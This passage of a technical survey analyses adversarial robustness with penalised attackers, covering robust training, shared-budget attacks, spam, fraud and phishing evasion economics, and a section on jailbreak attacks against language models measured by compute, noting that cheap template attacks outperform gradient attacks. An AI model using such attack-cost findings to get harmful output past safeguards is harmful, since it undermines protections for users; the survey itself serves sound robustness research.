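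For larger budgets, the attacker reaches a success rate s when b equals s times the mean distance of the nearest share s of the inputs. The nearest 80% of B's inputs have a mean distance of 1.25, and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, as in the table. A defender therefore wants to raise the mean distance of the nearest inputs and can ignore the rest. Ho-Nguyen and Wright identify this mean with conditional value-at-risk, which investors use to measure the average of their worst outcomes. It leaves out inputs like message E, which made the overall mean misleading.

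### Training against a penalised attacker

In 2017, Sinha and colleagues used the penalty to train neural networks. They wanted to minimise the worst average loss under a shared budget, but for a deep network this is intractable at an arbitrary budget. So they fixed the price, which they call γ, and accepted whatever budget the attacker then spends. Each training example z₀ contributes

max over z of ( loss(z) − γ·c(z, z₀) ),

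where c is the cost of moving z₀ to z. Success is graded here. At each training step, the algorithm climbs uphill on loss minus penalty to find an altered example, and then updates the network on it.

Climbing uphill is sure to find the best alteration only if there is a single peak, and a quadratic penalty can ensure that. Suppose the slope of the loss along any straight line changes by at most L per unit of distance. The slope of a penalty of γr²/2 rises by exactly γ per unit. If γ is larger than L, the slope of loss minus penalty falls all along the line, so there can be only one peak.

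A linear penalty doesn't help in this way, because its slope is constant once the input has moved. Subtracting it doesn't change the curvature of the bumps in the loss. Suppose the loss is 1 − cos z, the original input is z = 0 and the penalty is 0.5 per unit. An attack that climbs from the original input stays there and scores 0, although moving to z = 2.6 would score 0.56. Raising the penalty above the steepest slope of the loss makes the problem easy, but only because the original input then always has the highest score.

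The choice of norm matters for the same reason. A squared L∞ penalty depends only on the pixel that changes most, so it adds no curvature when the other pixels change, and Sinha and colleagues had to use a heuristic for it. The network must also be smooth. Many networks use ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, and they use ELU, a smooth alternative.

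They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with γ set to 0.04 times the average L2 length of an image. The loss minus the penalty had the required curvature for 98% of the training images. All the networks had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. Under PGD attacks, the networks trained on attacked images did better than the ordinary one, and the network trained with the penalty was the most robust. Training with the penalty took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

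They also trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an attacker who altered the simulated motion and was penalised for doing so. The table gives the average number of steps before the pole fell or the cart went too far, with a maximum of 400.

| Test conditions | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
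| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These changes were not chosen by an attacker, so the result suggests that the training also helps against ordinary changes in conditions.

### A guarantee for small perturbations

The duality formula turns the training objective into a guarantee that, for any γ, the worst average loss under a shared budget b is at most γb plus the average of the penalised losses. The bound is exact when b equals the budget the penalised attacker uses. It applies directly to a given test set. To extend it to new data, Sinha and colleagues add an error term for the limited sample. They admit this term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots.

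The main objection is that the guarantee covers only small perturbations. The bound is valid only if the algorithm finds the true maximum for each input. This requires a large γ, and with a large γ the attacker barely changes the input. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ, the curvature condition failed for more than 10% of the images, and they say that the method then becomes a heuristic like the others. Compared with networks trained against large L∞ perturbations, their networks did better on imperceptible attacks and worse on large ones.

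The guarantee also applies to average loss, which is only a rough guide to the number of errors. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. Every error then has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so a guaranteed average of 0.1 allows errors on up to 14% of inputs.

### A fixed coefficient without the guarantee

Others have kept the fixed coefficient and given up the guarantee. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) trains networks against an attacker who maximises loss − λ‖δ‖₂, where δ is the change to the image. The penalty is linear, so a single peak is not guaranteed. Over the attack's five steps, the coefficient rises and the step size shrinks on a schedule that is the same for every image, so the attack first searches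 for a high loss and then reduces the distance.

The goal was robustness against kinds of attack not used in training. The argument relies on λ being the rate at which the worst loss rises as the budget grows. If training keeps the worst loss low at a small λ, the argument goes, an attack that moves the image slightly further can't raise the loss much.

On CIFAR-10, they tested the networks on seven unseen alterations, including recolouring, JPEG-style distortion, blur and random noise.

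| Training method | Clean accuracy | L2 attack | L∞ attack | Mean over unseen alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 80.43% | 54.17% | 48.12% | 55.37% |
| Perceptual distance (PAT) | 80.31% | 46.19% | 43.19% | 49.44% |
| Hard L2 budget | 78.59% | 51.48% | 45.60% | 47.72% |
| Hard L∞ budget | 79.98% | 38.45% | 53.41% | 40.84% |

On 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the mean over eight unseen alterations was 40.51%, compared with 37.35% for PAT, the next best method. PAT also uses a penalty, but measures distance using another neural network's response.

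The improvement is substantial, but the explanation is less convincing. Azizmalayeri and Rohban estimated how fast the loss rises with the budget for seven of the networks, and theirs had the lowest rate, 0.38. But the network with the second lowest rate, 0.63, was trained with a hard L∞ budget and did second worst of the seven on unseen alterations.

Another possible explanation is that the penalised attacker moves confidently classified images further and hardly moves images that the network already gets wrong. To test this, they gave the hard-budget methods smaller budgets for images with a low probability of the right label. The mean over unseen alterations rose from 40.84% to 44.52% for L∞, but only from 47.72% to 48.56% for L2. Varying the budget this way explains little of the gap between the L2 network and theirs.

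They also tried training with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which adjusts λ for each image to find the smallest successful change. This was so slow that they used only three classes of CIFAR-10. The resulting network lost accuracy faster than the others as the test budget grew, presumably because it had trained only on minimal changes.

### When a smooth loss replaces errors

Both training methods use a smooth loss in place of 0-or-1 error. Le and colleagues prove that this substitution can badly misrank classifiers, even if we could compute the worst-case loss exactly.

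Suppose ten inputs all belong to the same class in a two-class problem. The first classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.51 everywhere, so no attack can cause an error, and its cross-entropy is 0.673. The second gives the right label 0.49 on nine of the inputs and 0.99 on the tenth. It is wrong on nine inputs, but its average cross-entropy is lower, at 0.643. If the tenth input is far enough from any place where the second classifier is less confident, an attack with a limited budget barely changes that average.

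Le and colleagues show that for cross-entropy and several other common losses, there is an example like this at every positive budget, shared or hard. One classifier has no robust error and the other has a robust error as close to 100% as we like, but the second has the lower worst-case loss. They also prove that a loss always orders classifiers the same way as robust error only if it is 0-or-1 error on a different scale, with one value for all correct predictions of a label and a value higher by a fixed amount for all errors.

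Extreme reversals need specially constructed data, but milder ones occur in practice. Le and colleagues found that one trained network had both higher accuracy under attack and higher worst-case cross-entropy than another on the CIFAR-10 test set, whether the budget was shared or hard.

### An attack with a shared budget

Researchers had rarely tested networks against shared budgets. Bai and colleagues observed in 2023 that even papers that used shared budgets to motivate their training methods evaluated the networks with hard ones. They built a gradient attack for shared budgets. Its loss excludes misclassified images so that the attack doesn't waste budget on them.

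Le and colleagues split the attack into two stages. The first looks for a nearby error for each image:

1. Pick the few wrong labels that the network considers most likely, for example three on CIFAR-10.
2. Move the image towards each label in up to 16 steps, each a quarter of the budget long, and stop at the first error.
3. Halve the gap between the last correct point and the first error eight times, and keep the closest error found for any label.

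The second stage divides the budget among the images. When the goal is to cause errors, it uses the same nearest-first rule, and at most one image is attacked only in part. The attack uses smooth scores to search, but counts actual errors when dividing the budget. As with other attacks, the accuracy it reports is an upper bound on the true accuracy.

The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of six search methods achieved on one 18-layer network per dataset, with L∞ distance. The six include AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

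| Dataset | Budget | No attack | Limit on each image | Limit on root-mean-square | Limit on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

An accuracy of zero in the last column means that the budget is enough for an evasion on every image, so the mean of ρ(x) for that network is no larger than the budget. On CIFAR-100, the network still classifies more than a quarter of the images correctly under a hard budget of 8/255, although the mean of ρ(x) is no larger than 8/255.

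Le and colleagues' own search gave the lowest accuracy under the root-mean-square limit on all 18 networks they tested, while AutoAttack did best under hard budgets. Dividing the budget well also lowered accuracy by a large amount. Under the root-mean-square limit, Bai and colleagues' attack left the CIFAR-10 network with 46.71% accuracy. When Le and colleagues used the same attack only to find candidates and then divided the budget themselves, accuracy fell to 31.42%. Some of that drop came from extra candidates, because they also ran the attack at four times the budget and moved the misclassified images it found closer to the originals.

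Researchers use 8/255 as a hard limit because a change of that size is hard to see. Under a shared budget of 8/255, however, Le and colleagues' search can move a single image by up to 32/255, an eighth of the full range of colour values. The fall from 55.54% to 12.89% on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't mean that barely visible changes are four times as dangerous as we thought. A shared budget suits an attacker whose total resources are limited, such as the spammer with ten hours of rewriting. If the attacker is worried that someone will notice an altered image, each image needs its own limit or penalty.

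## Cheap and expensive evasions

An attacker can often alter the same input in several ways, and those most likely to work tend to require the largest changes. When success is either 0 or 1, the nearest error always gives the attacker the highest score. The choice is harder when success is graded, for example when a spammer doesn't know exactly how a filter works and can only estimate each version of a message's chance of getting through.

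Under a linear penalty, an evasion with success s and distance d is worth s − λd. Suppose a cheap evasion has success s₁ at distance d₁, and an expensive one has success s₂ at distance d₂. The expensive one is worth more if

s₂ − s₁ > λ(d₂ − d₁).

The attacker therefore chooses the expensive evasion only if its extra success exceeds λ times its extra distance. Its penalised score must also be above zero, because otherwise the attacker does at least as well by leaving the input unchanged.

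### Three ways to rewrite a message

Suppose a spam message has no chance of getting through unedited. A light edit moves it a distance of 1 and gives it a 0.4 chance, a partial rewrite moves it 2.5 and gives it a 0.6 chance, and a full rewrite moves it 4 and gives it a 0.9 chance.

| λ | Light edit | Partial rewrite | Full rewrite | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.65 | −1.1 | leave it alone |
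| 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.3 | light edit |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | light edit |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.3 | full rewrite |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.5 | full rewrite |

Above λ = 0.4, no attack is worthwhile. Compared with the light edit, the full rewrite adds 0.5 to the chance of success and 3 to the distance, so it scores higher when λ is below 0.5/3, or 1/6. Between 1/6 and 0.4, the light edit is best.

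The spammer never chooses the partial rewrite, because it beats the light edit only if λ is below 0.133 and beats the full rewrite only if λ is above 0.2.

A graph of success against distance shows why. A straight line from the light edit to the full rewrite passes through 0.65 at a distance of 2.5, and the partial rewrite lies below it at 0.6. Under a linear penalty, the spammer chooses only points on the upper concave envelope, the line formed by stretching a string over the top of all the options, starting from the option of doing nothing. If the partial rewrite had a 0.7 chance of success, it would lie above the straight line, and the spammer would choose it for any λ between 0.133 and 0.2.

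Other attackers do use options below the envelope. Under a hard budget of 3, the full rewrite is too distant, so the spammer would choose the partial one. With a quadratic penalty, the partial rewrite is best when λ is between about 0.031 and 0.038. But a spammer with a shared budget of 2.5 per message would skip it, because lightly editing half the messages and fully rewriting the other half gives a success rate of 0.65 at the same average distance.

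If λ falls from 0.17 to 0.16, the spammer switches from the light edit to the full rewrite and moves the message four times as far, but the value of the attack rises only from 0.23 to 0.26. A small error in λ can therefore make our predictions of the altered messages very wrong while barely changing the penalised score.

### Spammers who weigh gain against cost

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and an adversary. The adversary receives a gain when a spam message gets through and incurs a cost for each feature it changes. Its best strategy is to find the lowest-cost changes that get the message past the filter, and to make them only if their total cost is less than the gain. Dividing the adversary's payoff, gain minus cost, by the gain produces the penalised score, with cost in place of distance and λ equal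 to one over the gain.

Their filter was naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in other mail, then adds up the weights. Finding the cheapest set of changes is NP-hard even for this simple filter, but they got arbitrarily close by rounding the weights and building the solution one word at a time.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The adversary gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost 1 for each word added or replaced with a synonym. In another version of the test, it lost 0.1 for each added character. With λ = 1/20, the break-even point is therefore 20 words or 200 characters. They also built a filter that accounts for the adversary's changes. The table gives the number of spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message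 counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Adversary's changes | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the character | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Twenty words were enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter did almost as well as if there had been no attack, but this overstates its robustness because the adversary in the test chose its changes to fool the ordinary filter and didn't know the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides respond to each other over many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that helped spam through in one round stopped helping in the next, so spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful again.

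Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, wrote that earlier researchers had almost universally modelled evasion as a balance between fooling the classifier and the cost of doing so. In their own model, the attacker gains nothing if the classifier still catches the input. Once the input crosses the boundary, the attacker's gain increases with how innocent the input looks, so the attacker may keep changing it beyond the nearest error.

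### The feature with the most weight for its cost

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the adversary knows the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how well an attacker could do by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. They defined the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any input that the classifier accepts. This quantity plays the same role as ρ(x), the minimum adversarial distance.

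They mostly studied linear costs, in which changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ. The total cost is then a weighted L1 distance from the message the spammer most wants to send. For example, removing the product's name might cost more than removing any other word.

Against a linear classifier with continuous features, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and aᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. This ratio is the amount the classifier's output moves per unit of cost, so changing a feature with a lower ratio moves the output less for the same cost. If the output has to fall by g, the minimal cost is therefore g divided by the highest ratio.

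Suppose a filter measures sales talk, links and capital letters, and a message has to lower its total by 2.

| Feature | Weight | Cost per unit | Weight divided by cost | Cost of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales talk | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 2.67 |
| Links | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Capital letters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sender removes one unit of links, which is a change of distance 1. At λ = 0.6, the penalty is 0.6, leaving a net gain of 0.4. If the defender could stop senders from changing the links, the evasion with the smallest distance would be to remove two units of capital letters, a change of distance 2. The penalty would then be 1.2, which is more than the gain of 1, so the attack would end.

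Fixing the links ends the attack for any λ from 0.5 to 1. Above 1, the attack was already not worthwhile. Below 0.5, the sender switches to capital letters. Fixing the sales talk would make no difference at any λ, even though it has the largest weight, because changing it already carries too large a distance penalty.

The rule no longer works when features can only be on or off, such as whether a word appears in a message, because removing a word may not close the gap and the sender can't remove it twice. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given feature can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete. However, when all changes count equally, their method gets the spam past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of test messages. It starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and gradually makes it more like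 the spam. Each step removes one difference between the two messages, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result.

They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages: a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which is another kind of linear classifier. The table gives medians over the runs in which the attacker found a usable starting point, which excludes 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy.

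| Words the attacker could use | Filter | Words changed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |

The maximum entropy filter took fewer words to evade than naive Bayes because it had more words with very large weights. If we use Dalvi and colleagues' break-even point of 20 words, the median evasion found with the full dictionary is worthwhile against maximum entropy but not against naive Bayes.

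The formula omits the effort of sending test messages. A spammer who expects to send only a few messages might prefer the short word list, which requires about a tenth as many tests and only a few more changes to each message. If the spammer will reuse the results on millions of messages, the tests add very little work per message.

### People who want a favourable decision

Strategic classification applies the same formula to people, such as loan applicants, but some papers use a different scale. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, and people move to gain it if the move costs them at most 2. A cost of c per unit of distance in that paper is therefore equivalent to λ = c/2.

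The rule about weight and cost also holds for people facing a linear classifier. An institution that knows how much people will raise their scores can cancel out the effect by raising its threshold. Suppose a bank wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 50, and each applicant is willing to raise their score by up to 10 points. If the bank sets the threshold at 60, everyone who started at 50 or more can reach it and nobody else will try. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves that this shift always restores the original decisions when everyone has the same benefit and costs.

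The bank's shift depends on honest applicants changing their data too, so it wouldn't work for a spam filter. Senders of ordinary mail don't rewrite their messages to get past the filter, and Dalvi and colleagues assumed that only spam changes. A stricter filter would catch the rewritten spam, but it would also block legitimate messages near the boundary.

The applicants who started between 50 and 60 all bear a cost to get a decision that the bank wanted to give them anyway. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) uses the term social burden for the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. Higher costs always improve a classifier's penalised score, which is appropriate when the costs fall on spammers but not when they fall on qualified applicants.

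People's moves can also change the true label. A course may raise an applicant's test score by teaching them something useful, and then accepting them isn't a mistake. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* shows that, with a single score, the best threshold in this case lies between the original 50 and the shifted 60.

There is also evidence that people don't follow the formula very closely. If they did, they would either move exactly to the threshold or stay where they were, so there would be a spike of people at the threshold and a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare this prediction with three cases:

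- Lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best loan rates, but a 2003 dataset of scores shows no jump there.
- Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants near a rounding point a reason to post fake reviews. Researchers found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at those points.
- Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, because teachers were raising marks that fell just short. The jumps disappeared after reforms to the grading in 2012.

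The credit example is weak evidence, since lenders also use other information and have different cut-offs, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge. The exams suggest that the formula works when people know the rule exactly and can control the result, as the teachers could. An attacker who can test a classifier thousands of times is probably more like the teachers than like a loan applicant. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. This removes the spike and makes the thresholds less extreme.

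### Targets with different values

So far every successful evasion has counted the same, but a fraudster gains more from a $2,000 transaction than from a $20 one. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) defines the attacker's utility as the gain from an input minus the cost of altering it. Each input therefore has its own break-even cost, equal to its gain.

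In one test, an attacker tries to get fraudulent card payments past a detector. Changing the device type costs the attacker $0.10, a new email domain costs $0.20, and a different type of payment card costs $20, roughly the price of a stolen card on US-based darknet markets. The attacker gains the amount of the payment, so a fraudster would not buy a new card to get a $10 payment through, but would for a $2,000 payment.

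Their attack adapts the rule about weight and cost to nonlinear classifiers. At each step it makes the change that moves the classifier's output most per unit of cost, then recalculates. When compared with the minimum costs found by an exact search, the median evasion matched the minimum and the average was 1.8 times the minimum, but a few evasions were over 100 times the minimum.

Kireev and colleagues then compared two ways of training a defence. An equal-budget defence trains against an attacker who can spend the same amount on every input. A utility-based defence gives each input its own budget, equal to the attacker's gain from that input minus the smallest profit the attacker would accept.

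Training with an equal budget can make the most valuable fraud cheaper. Suppose a fraudster can apply for nine loans worth $1,000 each and one worth $100,000. Before training, the fraudster must spend $500 to get each small loan and $20,000 to get the large one. After training with an equal budget of $4,000, each small loan costs $4,500 to get and the large one costs $5,000.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
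|---|---|---|
| Robust error at a budget of $4,000 | 90% | 0% |
| Profit from small loans | $4,500 | $0 |
| Profit from the large loan | $80,000 | $95,000 |

By the usual measure the defence is perfect, but the fraudster's total profit has risen from $84,500 to $95,000.

Kireev and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a dataset of about 300,000 home-loan applicants. Equal-budget training did little to stop profit-seeking attackers. In some settings, including a budget of 4,000, the attacker's utility was higher than against an undefended model. But they measured utility as the average profit of successful attacks, which can rise because a defence stops the less profitable ones, so total profit may not have risen. Utility-based training worked better against profit-seeking attackers and about as well against attackers with an equal budget. Even when designed for attackers who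 wanted a profit of at least $1 million, it cut their success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

On the card payments, equal-budget training also helped against profit-seeking attackers. The choice of defence matters most when attackers' gains vary widely and don't match their costs.

Both defences rely on estimates of the attacker's costs and gains. The defender doesn't need exact costs, since a defence that works against an attacker with low costs will also work against one with higher costs. But Kireev and colleagues consider the need to estimate costs, budgets and gains the main limitation of their work. They also counted the whole loan as the gain, which is reasonable only for an applicant who never intends to repay it.

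A simpler defence is to ignore every feature that an attacker can change. This defence served as a baseline, and its effect on accuracy varied greatly.

| Task | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Detecting card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Predicting loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% |

Removing these features from the Twitter bot detector made the attack impossible with almost no loss in performance, so Kireev and colleagues saw no need to test their own defences on it.

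### Phishing sites and a few cheap features

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact minimal evasion cost for four classifiers that detect phishing websites. Its dataset describes each of 11,055 sites by 30 features, each marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker can only make features look more legitimate.

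A change that takes up to a day has a cost of one unit, and a change that takes several weeks has a cost of four. Since 95% of phishing campaigns end within 72 hours, changes that take weeks are mostly impractical.

| Type of feature | Examples | Cost of one step | Cost from suspicious to legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | links on the page, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Partly external | length of domain registration | 3 | 6 |
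| Infrastructure | age of domain, web traffic | 4 | 8 |

The four classifiers were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate. On 300 phishing sites that all four detected, the median evasion cost was 2 for every classifier, which is the cost of making one surface feature look fully legitimate. For each classifier, three features accounted for at least 82% of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions. For one of the classifiers based on decision trees, these were the links on the page, the security certificate and the place where the page's forms send their data. Allagan and colleagues gave the certificate a low cost because anyone can get a basic one for free.

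They also report the average share of sites that survive over all budgets from 0 to 18. For the detected sites, this is 1 − V(λ) at a break-even cost of 18. The values are between 0.076 and 0.092, so the penalised score is about 0.9 for all four classifiers. These values may be slightly wrong. Every evasion costs at least 1, so the average can't be below 1/18 (about 0.056), but they report averages as low as 0.042 for a smaller set of features.

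Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features matters more than the choice of classifier. Their supporting proposition is that if a share α of the detected sites can escape detection with one change of the lowest possible cost, c, then at least a share α have an evasion cost of at most c. The penalised score V(λ) on the detected sites is therefore at least α(1 − λc). With all 30 features, α was 0.31 and c was 1, so at λ = 0.5 the score is at least 0.155.

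The proposition is true but weaker than their conclusion. The share α depends on the classifier, and the proposition doesn't show that α must be large for every classifier. A classifier that gave the cheap features no weight would have an α of zero, though it might be much less accurate. As evidence that the choice of classifier matters little, they report that four ordinary classifiers, trained without any defence, all had the same median cost.

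Their tests with fewer features show how hard it is to remove the cheap evasions. In one, they kept only eight features, mostly infrastructure but still including the security certificate. The median cost was still 2, and at least 97% of the cheapest evasions changed the certificate first. When they also prevented the attacker from making infrastructure features fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of the sites had no evasion within a budget of 18 against three of the four classifiers. These were mainly sites whose certificates already looked legitimate, so the attacker had no cheap change left to make. Logistic regression, the only linear classifier, still had an evasion for every site. Accuracy with only eight features was 86.9% to 90.4%.

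Changing the costs had similar effects to fixing a feature in the filter that measures sales talk, links and capital letters:

- When they doubled the cost of every surface feature, the median evasion cost doubled to 4 and the same three features accounted for most of the changes.
- When they halved or doubled the cost of infrastructure features, the median stayed at 2, because the cheapest evasions rarely used them.
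- When they tripled the cost of changing the certificate alone, the median rose to 3 with the eight features but stayed at 2 with all 30, because attackers could use other surface features.

The dataset dates from 2015 and leaves out many of the signals that modern detectors use, so the exact costs may not apply today. Allagan and colleagues also assigned the costs themselves. Real attackers have options that the model leaves out, such as adding harmless-looking content to a page. These options could lower the minimum cost of evasion but not raise it.

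### Pricing attacks on language models in computation

Attacks on language models have no obvious measure of distance. An attacker who wants a chatbot to write something harmful can phrase the request in any way, and may not care how much the final wording differs from the original. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the effort of an attack by the computation it uses. It argues that the usual measure, the success rate after a fixed number of attempts, counts every attempt equally, although some kinds of attack use far more computation than others.

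They measured ten models on a benchmark of 200 harmful requests. For each request, an attack made up to ten attempts, stopping when another model classified one as successful. After each number of attempts, they recorded the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded and the average computation used so far. Plotting the share against the computation gives a risk-compute curve. It is similar to a robustness curve, but its horizontal axis is an average over all requests, as in a shared budget, instead of a limit on each one.

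Their main measure is the computation needed for half the requests to succeed. The table gives this in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets. The attacks either use the model's internal gradients, have a second model rewrite the request, or use ready-made templates.

| Model | Gradients | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
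| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The gradient attack needs 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while templates need only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are well protected against attacks that need a lot of computation but not against those that need little.

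To apply the choice rule, suppose each TFLOP carries a penalty of 0.01 of a success. Against the largest Qwen2.5 model, using templates until half the requests succeed is worth at least 0.5 − 0.228, or about 0.27. The gradient attack incurs a penalty of 4 to reach the same success rate, so it isn't worthwhile. Templates were also the better choice on the smallest model, at 0.42 compared with 0.30. On every model in the table, the gradient attack used more computation than templates and was no more successful, so an attacker with access to templates would have no reason to use it, whatever the penalty per TFLOP. The 20-fold increase therefore does little to deter such an attacker.

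On the Qwen3 model without extra safety training, rewriting used more computation than templates but succeeded on 98% of requests, compared with 86% for templates. An attacker with cheap enough computation might prefer rewriting.

Most of the 20-fold increase also comes from running a larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate computation in proportion to the number of parameters, and the largest Qwen2.5 model has about 15 times as many as the smallest. An attack that needed the same number of steps on both would therefore use about 15 times as much computation on the larger one. Computation for the template attack rises less, probably in part because the total includes the model that judges the answers, which stays the same size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) likewise found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training,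 and that attacks succeeded more often as attackers used more computation.

More safety training didn't always increase the computation an attacker needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after each stage of its training. Template attacks needed 9.2 TFLOPs to succeed on half the requests on the base model and 52.4 after the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers. The figure fell to 40.9 and then 25.7 after two later stages. For the Qwen3 model, extra safety training increased the computation needed for rewriting and template attacks but made the gradient attack much more effective. The curves for the two Qwen3 models cross under the rewriting attack, and the model without the extra training is more robust when the attacker has little computation.

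They also report average efficiency, which they define as the area under the risk-compute curve divided by the total computation. That definition gives an average success rate with no units, much like the area measures for image classifiers. But their results are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation must differ from the formula they give.

Computation is only a rough guide to what an attacker pays. Someone using a commercial chatbot pays for access, not for each operation, and risks losing their account. An attacker can also use the result of one search many times. When Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared gradient attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 15% of the requests succeeded.

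Their measure also counts every success equally. For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the computation needed to succeed on half the requests varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment among those needing the most and cybercrime among those needing the least. An attacker interested only in cybercrime would therefore need much less computation than the average. Similarly, the fraudster in the invented loan example could profit from one large loan even though the defence looked perfect by the usual measure.

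## Choosing the distance, and moves that change the true label

A value of λ can only be interpreted with its unit of distance, which may be a colour value, a word, a day's work or a trillion arithmetic operations. Measuring the same moves with a different distance can also change which of two classifiers ranks higher. If λ is small, the attacker may gain by moving an input so far that it truly belongs to another class. The score then counts a classifier as wrong for correctly recognising the new class.

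### Two classifiers that swap places

Suppose each input has two features. One classifier uses only the first feature, and an attacker has to lower that feature by 1 to fool it. A second classifier uses the sum of the two features, and the attacker has to lower that sum by 1.7. Assume neither amount varies between inputs.

The first classifier's minimum adversarial distance is 1 under all three usual norms. Against the second, the attacker can lower both features by 0.85. That move has an L2 length of 1.2 but an L∞ length of 0.85.

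| Distance | One feature, ρ | Two features, ρ | One feature, V at λ = 0.5 | Two features, V at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.575 |

The two-feature classifier is more robust under L2 and less robust under L∞. Changing λ doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the order within each row is the same at every λ that separates the two scores.

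The conflict gets worse with more features. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, the L2 length of the change is about 55 times its L∞ length. Fooling a classifier that weighs all the numbers equally could therefore take an L2 change 50 times as large as fooling one that uses a single number, but a smaller L∞ change.

Changing the units of one feature can have the same effect as changing the norm. If we measure the first feature in a unit half as large, all its values double. The one-feature classifier's L2 distance rises from 1 to 2, but the two-feature classifier's rises only from 1.2 to 1.52, so the one-feature classifier is now more robust. Rescaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1, as Rajhans and Khawarey did with their security data, makes the result independent of the original units, but it assumes that a change of one standard deviation is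 equally hard to make in every feature.

### Three meanings of success

So far, an attack has succeeded if the classifier's label for the altered input x′ differs from the true label of the original. Diochnos and colleagues describe this definition and two others, which can give very different scores. In one, the attack succeeds if the classifier gives x′ a different label than it gave the original. In the other, it succeeds if the classifier's label for x′ differs from the true label of x′.

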